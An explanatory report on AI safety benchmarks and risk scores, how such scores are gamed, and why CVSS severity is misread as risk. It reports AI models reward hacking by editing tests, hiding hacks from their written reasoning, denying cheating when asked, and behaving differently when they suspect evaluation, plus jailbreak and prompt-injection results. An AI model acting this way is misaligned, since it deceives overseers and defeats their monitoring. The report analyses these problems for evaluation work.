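### The jailbreak version

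The original benchmark includes some mildly deceptive prompts but few serious attempts to defeat a system's safeguards. To test resistance to such attempts, MLCommons released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which applies attack techniques such as role-playing and encoded text to 1,200 prompts. MLCommons calls the drop from a system's normal safety score to its score under attack the Resilience Gap. If 80% of responses are safe normally and 60% under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points.

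MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 text systems it tested got a lower grade under attack than they did normally, six of them by two grades. The other four also scored lower under attack, but not by enough to change their grades. No system got a grade above Good under attack.

On the page, the boundary between Very Good and Good is 7.7% violations, and the boundary between Good and Fair is 23.1%. Both imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system that violates the standard on more than a fifth of the prompts can therefore be graded Good, but it would be graded Poor against the 2% reference in the earlier example.

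Another problem is the judge, whose error rates MLCommons gives as 17.1% "false safe" and 29.7% "false unsafe". MLCommons warns that these rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. The second rate must not be the share of harmless responses flagged in this test, because then even a perfectly behaved system would appear to have 29.7% violations and would get a Fair, and three systems got a Very Good for normal safety. MLCommons must have defined the rate differently or measured it on a harder sample. It left the systems anonymous in this draft and planned to name them in version 1.0, due in early 2026.

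### RiskRubric's six pillars

RiskRubric covers more ground than AILuminate. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes a one-page report card for each of more than 40 models, with monthly updates. The card grades six "pillars":

- **Transparency:** what the developer discloses about data, training and licence terms
- **Reliability:** how consistent the model's answers are
- **Security:** resistance to prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code
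- **Privacy:** whether the model asks for personal data or leaks its training data
- **Safety:** how well it filters harmful content
- **Reputation:** the model's history and improvement over time

The tests include more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts. Each of the six pillars gets a score from 0 to 100, and a formula combines these scores into an overall score and a letter grade from A to F. In September 2025, overall scores ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of models got an A or a B, according to Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025).

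The score is a composite in the full sense, because a published licence and a blocked attack are different kinds of thing. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, gives the weights for the original version and for a second version that the Alliance announced in June 2026. The table applies both to two hypothetical systems, on the assumption that the formula is a plain weighted sum:

| Pillar | 2025 weight | 2026 weight | System X | System Y |
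|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 50 | 100 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 80 | 50 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 80 | 80 |
| Excessive Agency | 0% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| **Total, 2025 weights** | | | **75.5** | **75.5** |
| **Total, 2026 weights** | | | **75.2** | **77.2** |

Y is much easier to attack than X, but its developer documents it thoroughly. Under the 2025 weights the two tie, because 50 extra points for transparency offset 30 fewer for security. Under the 2026 weights Y scores higher. Documenting the training data doesn't by itself make a system harder to attack, so the offset makes little sense for a buyer worried about attacks. It makes more sense for one who mainly wants to know whether a vendor is open about its product.

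A model with a security score of 0 and perfect scores elsewhere would get 75 overall under the old weights and 80 under the new ones. Hugging Face suggests setting a minimum overall score for procurement or deployment, such as 75, which this model would meet.

### Why a chat grade does not carry over to an agent

For AILuminate, MLCommons grades each system in one fixed configuration. Under its definitions, any change that affects how the system gets from prompt to response makes it a different system. Giving a graded chat model a mailbox and a payment tool is a large change to that process, so the resulting agent has no grade.

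AILuminate also does not test for some of the ways agents fail. An agent can wire money to the wrong account while sending a polite message, and a judge who reads only the message would miss the error. AILuminate is designed around malicious users, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. In the 2025 agent red-teaming competition, instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded almost five times as often as attacks through the chat window.

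A correction factor wouldn't solve the problem, because the change of setting raises some models' scores and lowers others. When Emmerson and colleagues tested models on reworded requests, Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 80.3 for safety and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.3. In their simulated deployments, which are closer to an agent's work, Qwen fell to 64.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88.1. A buyer who compared only the first scores would have missed this 24-point gap.

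MLCommons has responded by designing a separate scheme for agents. It asked experts which tests a decision maker would need before launching an agent that can place orders or issue refunds (MLCommons, 2025). *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) describes one result, a prototype that rates an agent on one task at a time, such as airline booking.

The ladder has levels from R0 to R5. An agent must first show that it can do the task (R1) and then that it stays within the task's scope (R2). At R3 it has to protect confidential information, stay under the user's control and handle unusual circumstances. R4 covers resistance to attack, and R5 covers consistent and helpful behaviour more generally. Since an agent has to pass the levels in order, it can't make up for poor security with strong task performance.

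Security comes late in the order, partly because agents that fail the earlier levels are rarely secure anyway, and partly to save testing effort. The drawback is that a company that deploys an agent at R1 or R2 has no security result for it, though it can see this from the level, which it could not from an average. The first release only established the base of the ladder, using existing research benchmarks, so it is more a design for grading agents than a set of grades.

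### RiskRubric's agent extension

The Cloud Security Alliance instead extended its existing score, RiskRubric. The second version covers models, agents and MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Evaluators are to test agents, including their tools, memory and planning, on whole tasks. A new pillar, Excessive Agency, measures whether a system stays within its scope. It replaces Reputation, which Catteddu says conflated the vendor's record with the model's behaviour.

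These changes address the main gaps in a chat grade. If System Y were an agent that often exceeded its scope and scored 50 on the new pillar, its total would fall from 77.2 to 72.4, below X's. But the pillar accounts for only 16% of the total, and security's weight falls from 25% to 20%. The Alliance also plans to adjust the scoring for each type of system, so the final weights for agents may differ.

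The second version also ends the reliance on one testing company. Several firms, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, will run their own tests under a common method, and a confidence index will rise with the number of firms that contributed to a score. This is an improvement, but a higher index does not necessarily mean stronger evidence, because three firms that used similar attacks could all miss the same weakness.

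The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rates. Scores from different firms will therefore be comparable only if the common method specifies details such as the number of attack attempts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) is best treated as a draft. It appeared in June, when the platform was still due to launch in the third quarter. SecurityBrief reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the paper and helped develop the scoring method, and that Tumeryk is an official scoring provider with its own product in beta. The Alliance requires testing firms to disclose when they score their own products or an affiliate's, but this rule doesn't cover a testing firm's interest in a method that suits its tools.

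### Capping the score

Capping the total score can stop good results from offsetting a dangerous one. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent from 0 to 100 on ten components and takes a weighted sum. Security counts for only 8%, so an agent that scored zero on security could still get 92. The paper therefore limits the total to 30 if the score for security, for faithfulness to what the tools returned, or for consistency of execution is 29.9 or lower.

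The cap deals with the extreme case, but it makes the total drop sharply at the threshold. An agent with perfect scores on everything except security gets a total of 94.4 if its security score is 30, but only 30 if its security score is 29.9. A tiny change in a judge's assessment can therefore lower the total by 64 points. Above the threshold, the weighted sum works as before, so a cap set at this level wouldn't affect RiskRubric's System Y, which has 50 for security.

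Averaging can also undo the effect of a cap. Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks. GPT-5's score was capped at 30 on two tasks, a jailbreak and an email task with a prompt injection, but was at least 90 on the other seven. Its overall score is the mean of the nine, 80.6, so someone who saw only that score would not know about the two critical failures. To preserve the warning, the cap would have to apply to the overall score as well.

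The results are weak evidence about the models. Each model tried each task once, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which also came first with 95.1. The behaviour labels also don't always match the scores. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 got 91 points and the label "Unsafe_Compliance", which is supposed to mean that the agent carried out a malicious instruction. GPT-5 got 30 points and a label for agents that avoid harm because they misunderstand the task. At least one of the two measures must be wrong on this task.

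### Choosing between the mean and the worst case

The Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, lets readers choose between the mean of all responses and the worst response to each item. It covers the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

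Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B show why the switch is useful. They tie at about 72.4 on the average view, but on the worst-case view Llama scores 35.8 and Gemma 50.3. A simplified example shows how this can happen, with five versions of each item and two models that both fail on 10% of responses. If one model fails every version of the same 10% of items, its worst-case score is 90. If the other model's failures are scattered at random, its worst-case score is about 59, because it has a 0.9^5 chance of handling all five versions of an item safely. The gap between the two views therefore partly reflects how predictable a model's failures are, which matters to someone who can retry a request.

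The worst-case score also has a weakness, because it depends on how the items are rewritten. Adding more versions of each item would lower every system's score. A human checker also found that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, and only 67% did for manipulation. One badly rewritten version can determine an item's worst-case result, but it has less effect on the mean.

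In both views, a good score on one risk can offset a bad score on another. The overall grades match a simple mean of the four risk scores. In the dashboard's table of companies, xAI and Z.ai both get a C+, with overall scores of 59.6 and 59.3, but xAI scores ten points higher than Z.ai on cyber offence and about seven points lower on manipulation. A reader who worries about only one of these risks needs its separate score, which the dashboard also shows.

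The dashboard also lets readers count a model's general capability against it, using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. A zero on any component then makes the total zero, without the sudden drop in AgentAudit's scoring. But moderate weaknesses lower the total much less. With RiskRubric's 2025 weights, this method would give System X 74.6 and System Y 73.6, so their large difference in security would still barely show in the totals.

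### The case for grades, and how buyers use them

The makers of these schemes argue that buyers already make these decisions with less information. Sima describes engineers waiting in approval queues and risk decisions that turn into guesswork. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, adds that developers under pressure tend to pick the most popular or powerful model. At AILuminate's launch, Camille François of Columbia University argued for a shared standard, which she expected to build trust in a fractured field, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

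Specialists may underrate this argument. A small company can't red-team dozens of models, and it probably won't read a 12,000-prompt test report. If the alternative is a vendor's brochure, even a crude third-party grade is likely to help, provided the buyer knows what it covers.

There is little evidence of how buyers use the grades. Catteddu says RiskRubric's first year showed that its grades are useful in procurement, but gives no cases or figures. MLCommons (2026) describes a use it hopes for, inviting companies to refer to AILuminate's labels when they assess vendors. The closest data on readers come from the survey of 21 dashboard users, who gave mixed answers on whether an overall score is enough to call a company safe. However, they were volunteers exploring a website and were not making a purchase.

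McGregor and colleagues propose that buyers use their ladder to narrow the field, then test the few remaining agents in their own setting. AILuminate's grades also suit this screening role, since MLCommons claims only that they can reveal problems. RiskRubric's overall score suits it less well, because a single cut-off can let through a system with terrible security. Reavis describes a safer procedure, in which the security team sets minimum scores for individual pillars and adds safeguards where a model is weak. A buyer who follows it would set a minimum for security and have little use for the overall letter grade.

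## How AI scores are gamed

When buyers set a minimum security score, vendors have a reason to reach it as cheaply as possible, which may not mean making the product safer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people use them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the better-known form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

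A safety score depends on how safe the system is, but also on luck, the choice of test questions and what the judge can detect. Pressure to raise the score tends to change whichever of these is easiest to change. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, as it did in some of the cases below.

### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million of these contests and audited 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena had let a few companies test unreleased variants privately and withhold any scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

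Luck alone can make this practice worthwhile. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each measured score is the true level plus a normally distributed random error. The chance that one variant scores less than z standard deviations above the true level is Φ(z), the cumulative probability of the normal curve. The best score is below z only if all 27 scores are, so

P(best < z) = Φ(z)^27

The best of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true level, and half the time it is more than 1.95 above. The chance that it is less than one standard deviation above is 0.84^27, or about 1%.

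The same arithmetic applies to an attack success rate, where the vendor wants the lowest figure. The last column below assumes that every variant of an agent has a true rate of 5% and faces 200 independent attacks:

| Equally good variants tested | Average best score, in standard deviations above the true level | Average lowest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.7% |
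| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.6% |

A vendor with 27 variants can expect to advertise less than half the true rate without improving anything. The usual margin of error doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the published test were the only one.

In practice, some variants are better than others, and choosing the best is ordinary product development. If the variants' true levels vary as much as the random error does, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will beat the average by about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the error. About half of that lead is real. The rest is random error, which retesting the winner on new questions would remove, on average.

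Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to test unreleased models privately. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing Cohere's model less often than rival models. They also point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. This may matter more to a buyer than the role of luck in the score, because the score could describe a different product.

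### Tuning to the test

A company can also train its model on material that resembles the test. Companies whose models appear more often in the Arena collect more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Increasing its share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard this as overfitting, meaning the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks. But real users wrote the questions, so some of the gain may be useful to users.

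A developer could game an agent's safety score by training the agent on a published list of attacks. The agent might then resist every attack on the list and still be vulnerable to new ones.

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more generally capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the computing used in training. Companies could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

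Suppose that existing models score, on average, half a point higher on safety for each extra point of capability. A new version of a company's model then scores 20 points higher on capability and 12 points higher on safety. The capability gain alone would predict 10 of those 12 safety points, so only 2 are left for the company's safety work to explain.

For harms caused by misunderstanding, it doesn't seem to matter to a buyer why a model is safer, because a model that follows instructions better will make fewer such mistakes. But greater capability also lets an agent do more damage when it does fail, and a benchmark that mostly measures capability won't show this.

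Later evidence suggests that attack success rates depend less on a model's capability than many other safety scores do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which reported on the 2025 red-teaming competition, found only a limited correlation between a model's resistance to attack and its size or capability. Developers would therefore probably find it harder to improve an attack success rate than those other scores just by building a bigger model.

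### Removing the visible sign of a problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might edit a test so that its faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

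Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only how often the model wrote about hacking would have reported a large improvement while silent hacking quadrupled.

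The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the training did not distinguish between the two. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

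Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this lost evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Any count of detected problems falls both when problems become rarer and when they become harder to detect. Planting known problems, as Apollo Research did to test Claude Code's classifier, helps distinguish the two. If the share of planted problems caught stays the same while the number of real problems detected falls, it is more likely that real problems have become rarer.

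### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can also often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use.

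This changes what a score measures. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. The expected score is

measured failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u

When a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its score depends almost entirely on how it behaves when it suspects one. But if the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the company needs to know how it behaves when it doesn't.

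Suppose a model fails in none of 1,000 independent runs. Taken at face value, this puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that case is about 7%. At that rate of suspicion, a company would need around 25,000 runs to lower this bound to 0.3%.

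A model can consider the possibility of a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently. When its behaviour doesn't change, a and u are equal and the suspicion doesn't distort the score. The same model may also suspect tests during real work, which would make the tests more representative. But a model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so it may have suspected a test in some of the remaining 4% of cases.

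In prompt injection tests, an attack success rate doesn't show what made the agent suspicious. Suspicion caused by the attacker's hidden instruction should also protect the agent in real use, but suspicion caused by fake customer records or unrealistic responses from mock tools may disappear after deployment.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a single score to decide when AI developers should stop building more capable models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure called perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that developers could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits they would cross only after showing adequate safeguards.

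Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over many pieces, and

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

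Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has continued to track progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also reveal sudden changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

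Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main problem with loss is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5. Lorica adds that the later o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149.

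A cap on loss would therefore still allow much progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models under a cap, since their developers would then put more effort into other methods. Kaplan worries about that shift because he thinks more reinforcement learning may be more dangerous.

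Losses are also hard to compare across companies because each company measures loss on its own code. Even on the same text, the loss depends on how a model divides the text into pieces. If the −ln p values for a passage add up to 90, a model that divides it into 100 pieces has a loss of 0.90, while one that divides it into 90 pieces has a loss of 1.00. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a difference in how GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text.

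A limit would also change developers' incentives. The measure has been reliable partly because it is hard to fake a low loss on text a model has never seen. Under a limit, though, a developer would want the loss to look high, and doing badly on a test is much easier than doing well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow AI progress.

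Some of these objections apply mainly to limits based on perplexity alone. Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity could work well as one of several warning signs, particularly if outsiders measured it. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

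### Defences against gaming

The simplest defence is to hide the test, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts. But a vendor that can submit many variants and see each score can still pick one that scored well by luck. Hiding a test also doesn't stop its owner from gaming it. OpenAI's competitors can't see its test code, but OpenAI can, and outsiders can't check the result.

Rotation, or replacing the questions regularly, limits what vendors can learn from earlier rounds. But scores from different rounds are comparable only if the tester runs some of the same models on both the old and new questions. Rotation alone also isn't enough to prevent gaming. Arena users can ask new questions every day, yet companies still gained from private testing and access to the data.

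Preregistration deals more directly with selective publication. The vendor states in advance which version it will submit, how many times it will run the test and which result it will publish. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit companies to, for example, three private variants at a time. If a company could test only three variants in total, the average advantage from luck would fall from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.85. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the remaining advantage.

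However, leaderboard operators can't see what a vendor does on its own computers, so a company can practice privately on a public test and register only when it expects to do well. Strict rules may also lead some vendors to opt out, as the providers that prohibited AILuminate testing did. A buyer making a large purchase can avoid most of these problems by choosing which version to test and commissioning a new test of it.

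Independent testers can enforce such rules and have less reason to flatter the product. But if the vendor chooses the tester, it can look for the most lenient one, a practice known in the bond market as ratings shopping. Independence from vendors is not always enough either. The Arena began as an academic project, but Singh and colleagues think its unequal treatment of companies may have grown out of a series of concessions to large providers.

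None of these defences stops a model from recognising a test. More realistic tests should help, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring relies on to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. For now, testers could at least publish the share of runs in which the model appeared to suspect a test, and the failure rate in the other runs.

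## CVSS and the reading of a severity score as risk

A score that nobody has gamed can still mislead if people use it to answer a question it wasn't built for. The best-documented case in computer security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It dates from 2005, and government agencies and the payment-card industry have written rules that use it. Promptfoo's bands for AI applications have the same boundaries as those of CVSS, and AIVSS, a score for vulnerabilities in agents, builds on CVSS.

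### What the base score rates

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns the CVSS standard. Under version 4.0, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, an analyst rates a vulnerability on eleven base metrics, each with a few fixed answers.

Five of the metrics describe the attack. They record whether the attacker can work over the internet or must be closer to the machine, whether they must get around a built-in defence, whether the attack depends on unusual conditions in the target, whether they need an account, and whether a user must do something, such as open a file. Three more rate the loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes data) and availability (the system stops working) on the vulnerable system, each as None, Low or High. The last three rate the same losses on other systems.

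The answers form a string called a vector, which a published procedure converts into a score. Sophos, a security company, lists the bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. An organisation can add threat metrics, which record whether attackers are using the flaw, and environmental metrics, which describe its own systems. If it adds neither, the calculation assumes the most severe values for both.

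### Scoring Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the encryption software OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. It didn't let them change data or stop the server. In version 4.0 its vector is

AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

The first five entries mean that the attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs no special conditions, privileges or user interaction. VC:H means a high loss of confidentiality on the vulnerable system, and the remaining entries indicate no other losses.

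The next step is to sort the answers into six groups and give each group a level, where 0 is the most severe:

| Group | Heartbleed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Access, privileges and user interaction | Network access, nothing else needed | 0 |
| Complexity and special requirements | Low, none | 0 |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | High for confidentiality only | 1 |
| Harm to other systems | None | 2 |
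| Exploit maturity | Not stated, so assumed to be under attack | 0 |
| Importance of what is lost | Not stated, so assumed high | 0 |

The levels form the code 001200, which the standard's lookup table matches to 8.8. But 8.8 is the score for the worst vectors with that code, and Heartbleed is milder. One of those worst vectors has a low loss of integrity and a high loss of availability where Heartbleed has none of either. That puts Heartbleed three steps below it, on a scale that allows eight steps before the next code down, which scores 8.0. Three-eighths of the 0.8-point gap is 0.3. The procedure averages this with the corresponding figures for three other groups, which are all zero, and subtracts the result:

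8.8 − (0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8.725

After rounding, Heartbleed scores 8.7 (High). If an analyst recorded that nobody had yet reported an attack or published exploit code, the score would drop to 6.6 (Medium). The choice of CVSS version changes the score even more. Version 2.0, the current version in 2014, gave Heartbleed only 5.0, while version 3.1 gives it 7.5.

The numbers in the lookup table come from expert opinion. FIRST (2023) groups the roughly 15 million possible vectors, counting the optional metrics, into 270 sets. Experts compared vectors from these sets to rank them by severity, and FIRST then spread the ranked sets over the scores available in each band. The result is close to an ordinal scale, so a flaw that scores 8.0 isn't necessarily twice as severe as one that scores 4.0.

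### Severity and risk

A base score measures how severe a vulnerability is in general. The risk to a particular company also depends on how likely an attack is, whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable machine, and what the company keeps on it. Heartbleed has the same base score on a bank's public website as on a disconnected test machine.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* has a section called "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", and FIRST kept the warning for version 4.0. The US National Vulnerability Database, where many people look up scores, also carries a warning that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Even so, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* from Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, tells customers that the score represents "the severity and risk of a vulnerability". It is understandable, then, that an executive might also read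 a severity score as a measure of risk.

Part of the reason may be that the base score is the easiest to find. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes base metrics but leaves users to add threat and environmental metrics with a calculator, which is a lot of work to do for every flaw on every machine. Version 4.0 at least calls for different labels, CVSS-B for a score that uses only base metrics and CVSS-BTE for one that also includes threat and environmental metrics.

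### How the score became a deadline

In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the bands to set deadlines. Its *BOD 19-02*, a binding order, required civilian federal agencies to fix Critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems within 15 days of detection and High ones within 30. Agencies therefore had half as much time to fix a flaw scored 9.0 as one scored 8.9.

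The order covered only systems that an outsider could reach, which brought in one element of risk. CISA also conceded that the base score alone was "insufficient to drive prioritization", and encouraged agencies to check first whether attackers were already using a flaw. But only the severity band triggered the deadline, and CISA sent each agency's leadership a scorecard that counted its Critical and High vulnerabilities. An agency that wanted a good scorecard had to fix those, even if it considered other flaws more dangerous.

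Companies that handle payment cards face a stricter cut-off. They need regular external scans of their systems, and a scan normally passes only if it finds no vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher, according to PCI SSC, the council that sets the industry's security standards. A scan that found Heartbleed would have failed even with its original score of 5.0.

The council makes an exception for flaws that only let an attacker knock a system offline, telling scanning companies not to fail systems for them because they don't expose cardholder data (PCI SSC, 2012). Such a flaw can score as high as Heartbleed, 7.5 in version 3.1 or 8.7 in version 4.0, because the standard treats a total loss of availability as being as severe as a total loss of confidentiality. The scanner can tell the two apart only from the vector. Scanning companies may also re-rank a vulnerability if they disagree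 with its score or can confirm that the risk is lower in the customer's environment. The rule has a single threshold, but to make it workable the council has had to let scanning companies consider more than the score.

### Do attackers use the flaws with high scores?

A deadline based on severity could still work well if attackers preferred severe flaws. Allodi and Massacci tested whether they do in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), borrowing the case-control design that linked smoking to lung cancer. Researchers using this design compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, to see whether a suspected cause is more common among the patients.

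The study's cases were about 1,300 vulnerabilities that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in real attacks. The researchers treated a high CVSS score as the suspected cause. They compared these cases with vulnerabilities from the National Vulnerability Database, which then held about 50,000, and from two smaller collections, one of published attack code and one of attack tools sold on black markets. To keep the comparison fair, they matched vulnerabilities by affected software, year and type of harm, and repeated the random sampling 400 times.

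They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score barely reduced the risk of attack. Published attack code was a somewhat better guide. Whether a flaw appeared in black-market tools was a much better one, with a benefit they compared to wearing a seat belt. In the 2014 journal version, they concluded that choosing flaws by their high scores was equivalent to choosing at random.

This may be slightly unfair to CVSS, because matching on type of harm, which is part of the score, removes some of the variation that might have predicted attacks. Symantec's records also miss attacks that its products didn't detect, and the study used version 2 of CVSS. But none of this changes the main problem, which is that attackers use very few of the many vulnerabilities that analysts rate as severe.

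*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities.

Suppose that 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities are exploited, and that half of all vulnerabilities, but 90% of the exploited ones, are rated High or Critical. A company that fixes everything with those ratings fixes 50,000 flaws, of which 1,260, or about one in 40, are exploited. It leaves the other 140 exploited flaws open because they are rated lower. Under these assumptions the score is somewhat useful, since only one in 71 flaws chosen at random would be exploited, but nearly all of the work still goes into flaws that nobody attacks.

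### Do analysts agree on the score?

A CVSS vector always produces the same score, but people don't necessarily agree on the vector. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to assess common types of vulnerability, and found that they answered some metrics differently even for the most widespread types. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants assessed the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a different severity rating from their earlier one. This is more worrying than disagreement between people, which might come from differences in training or employer.

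Most of the participants knew about the problem. 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful for assessing vulnerabilities.

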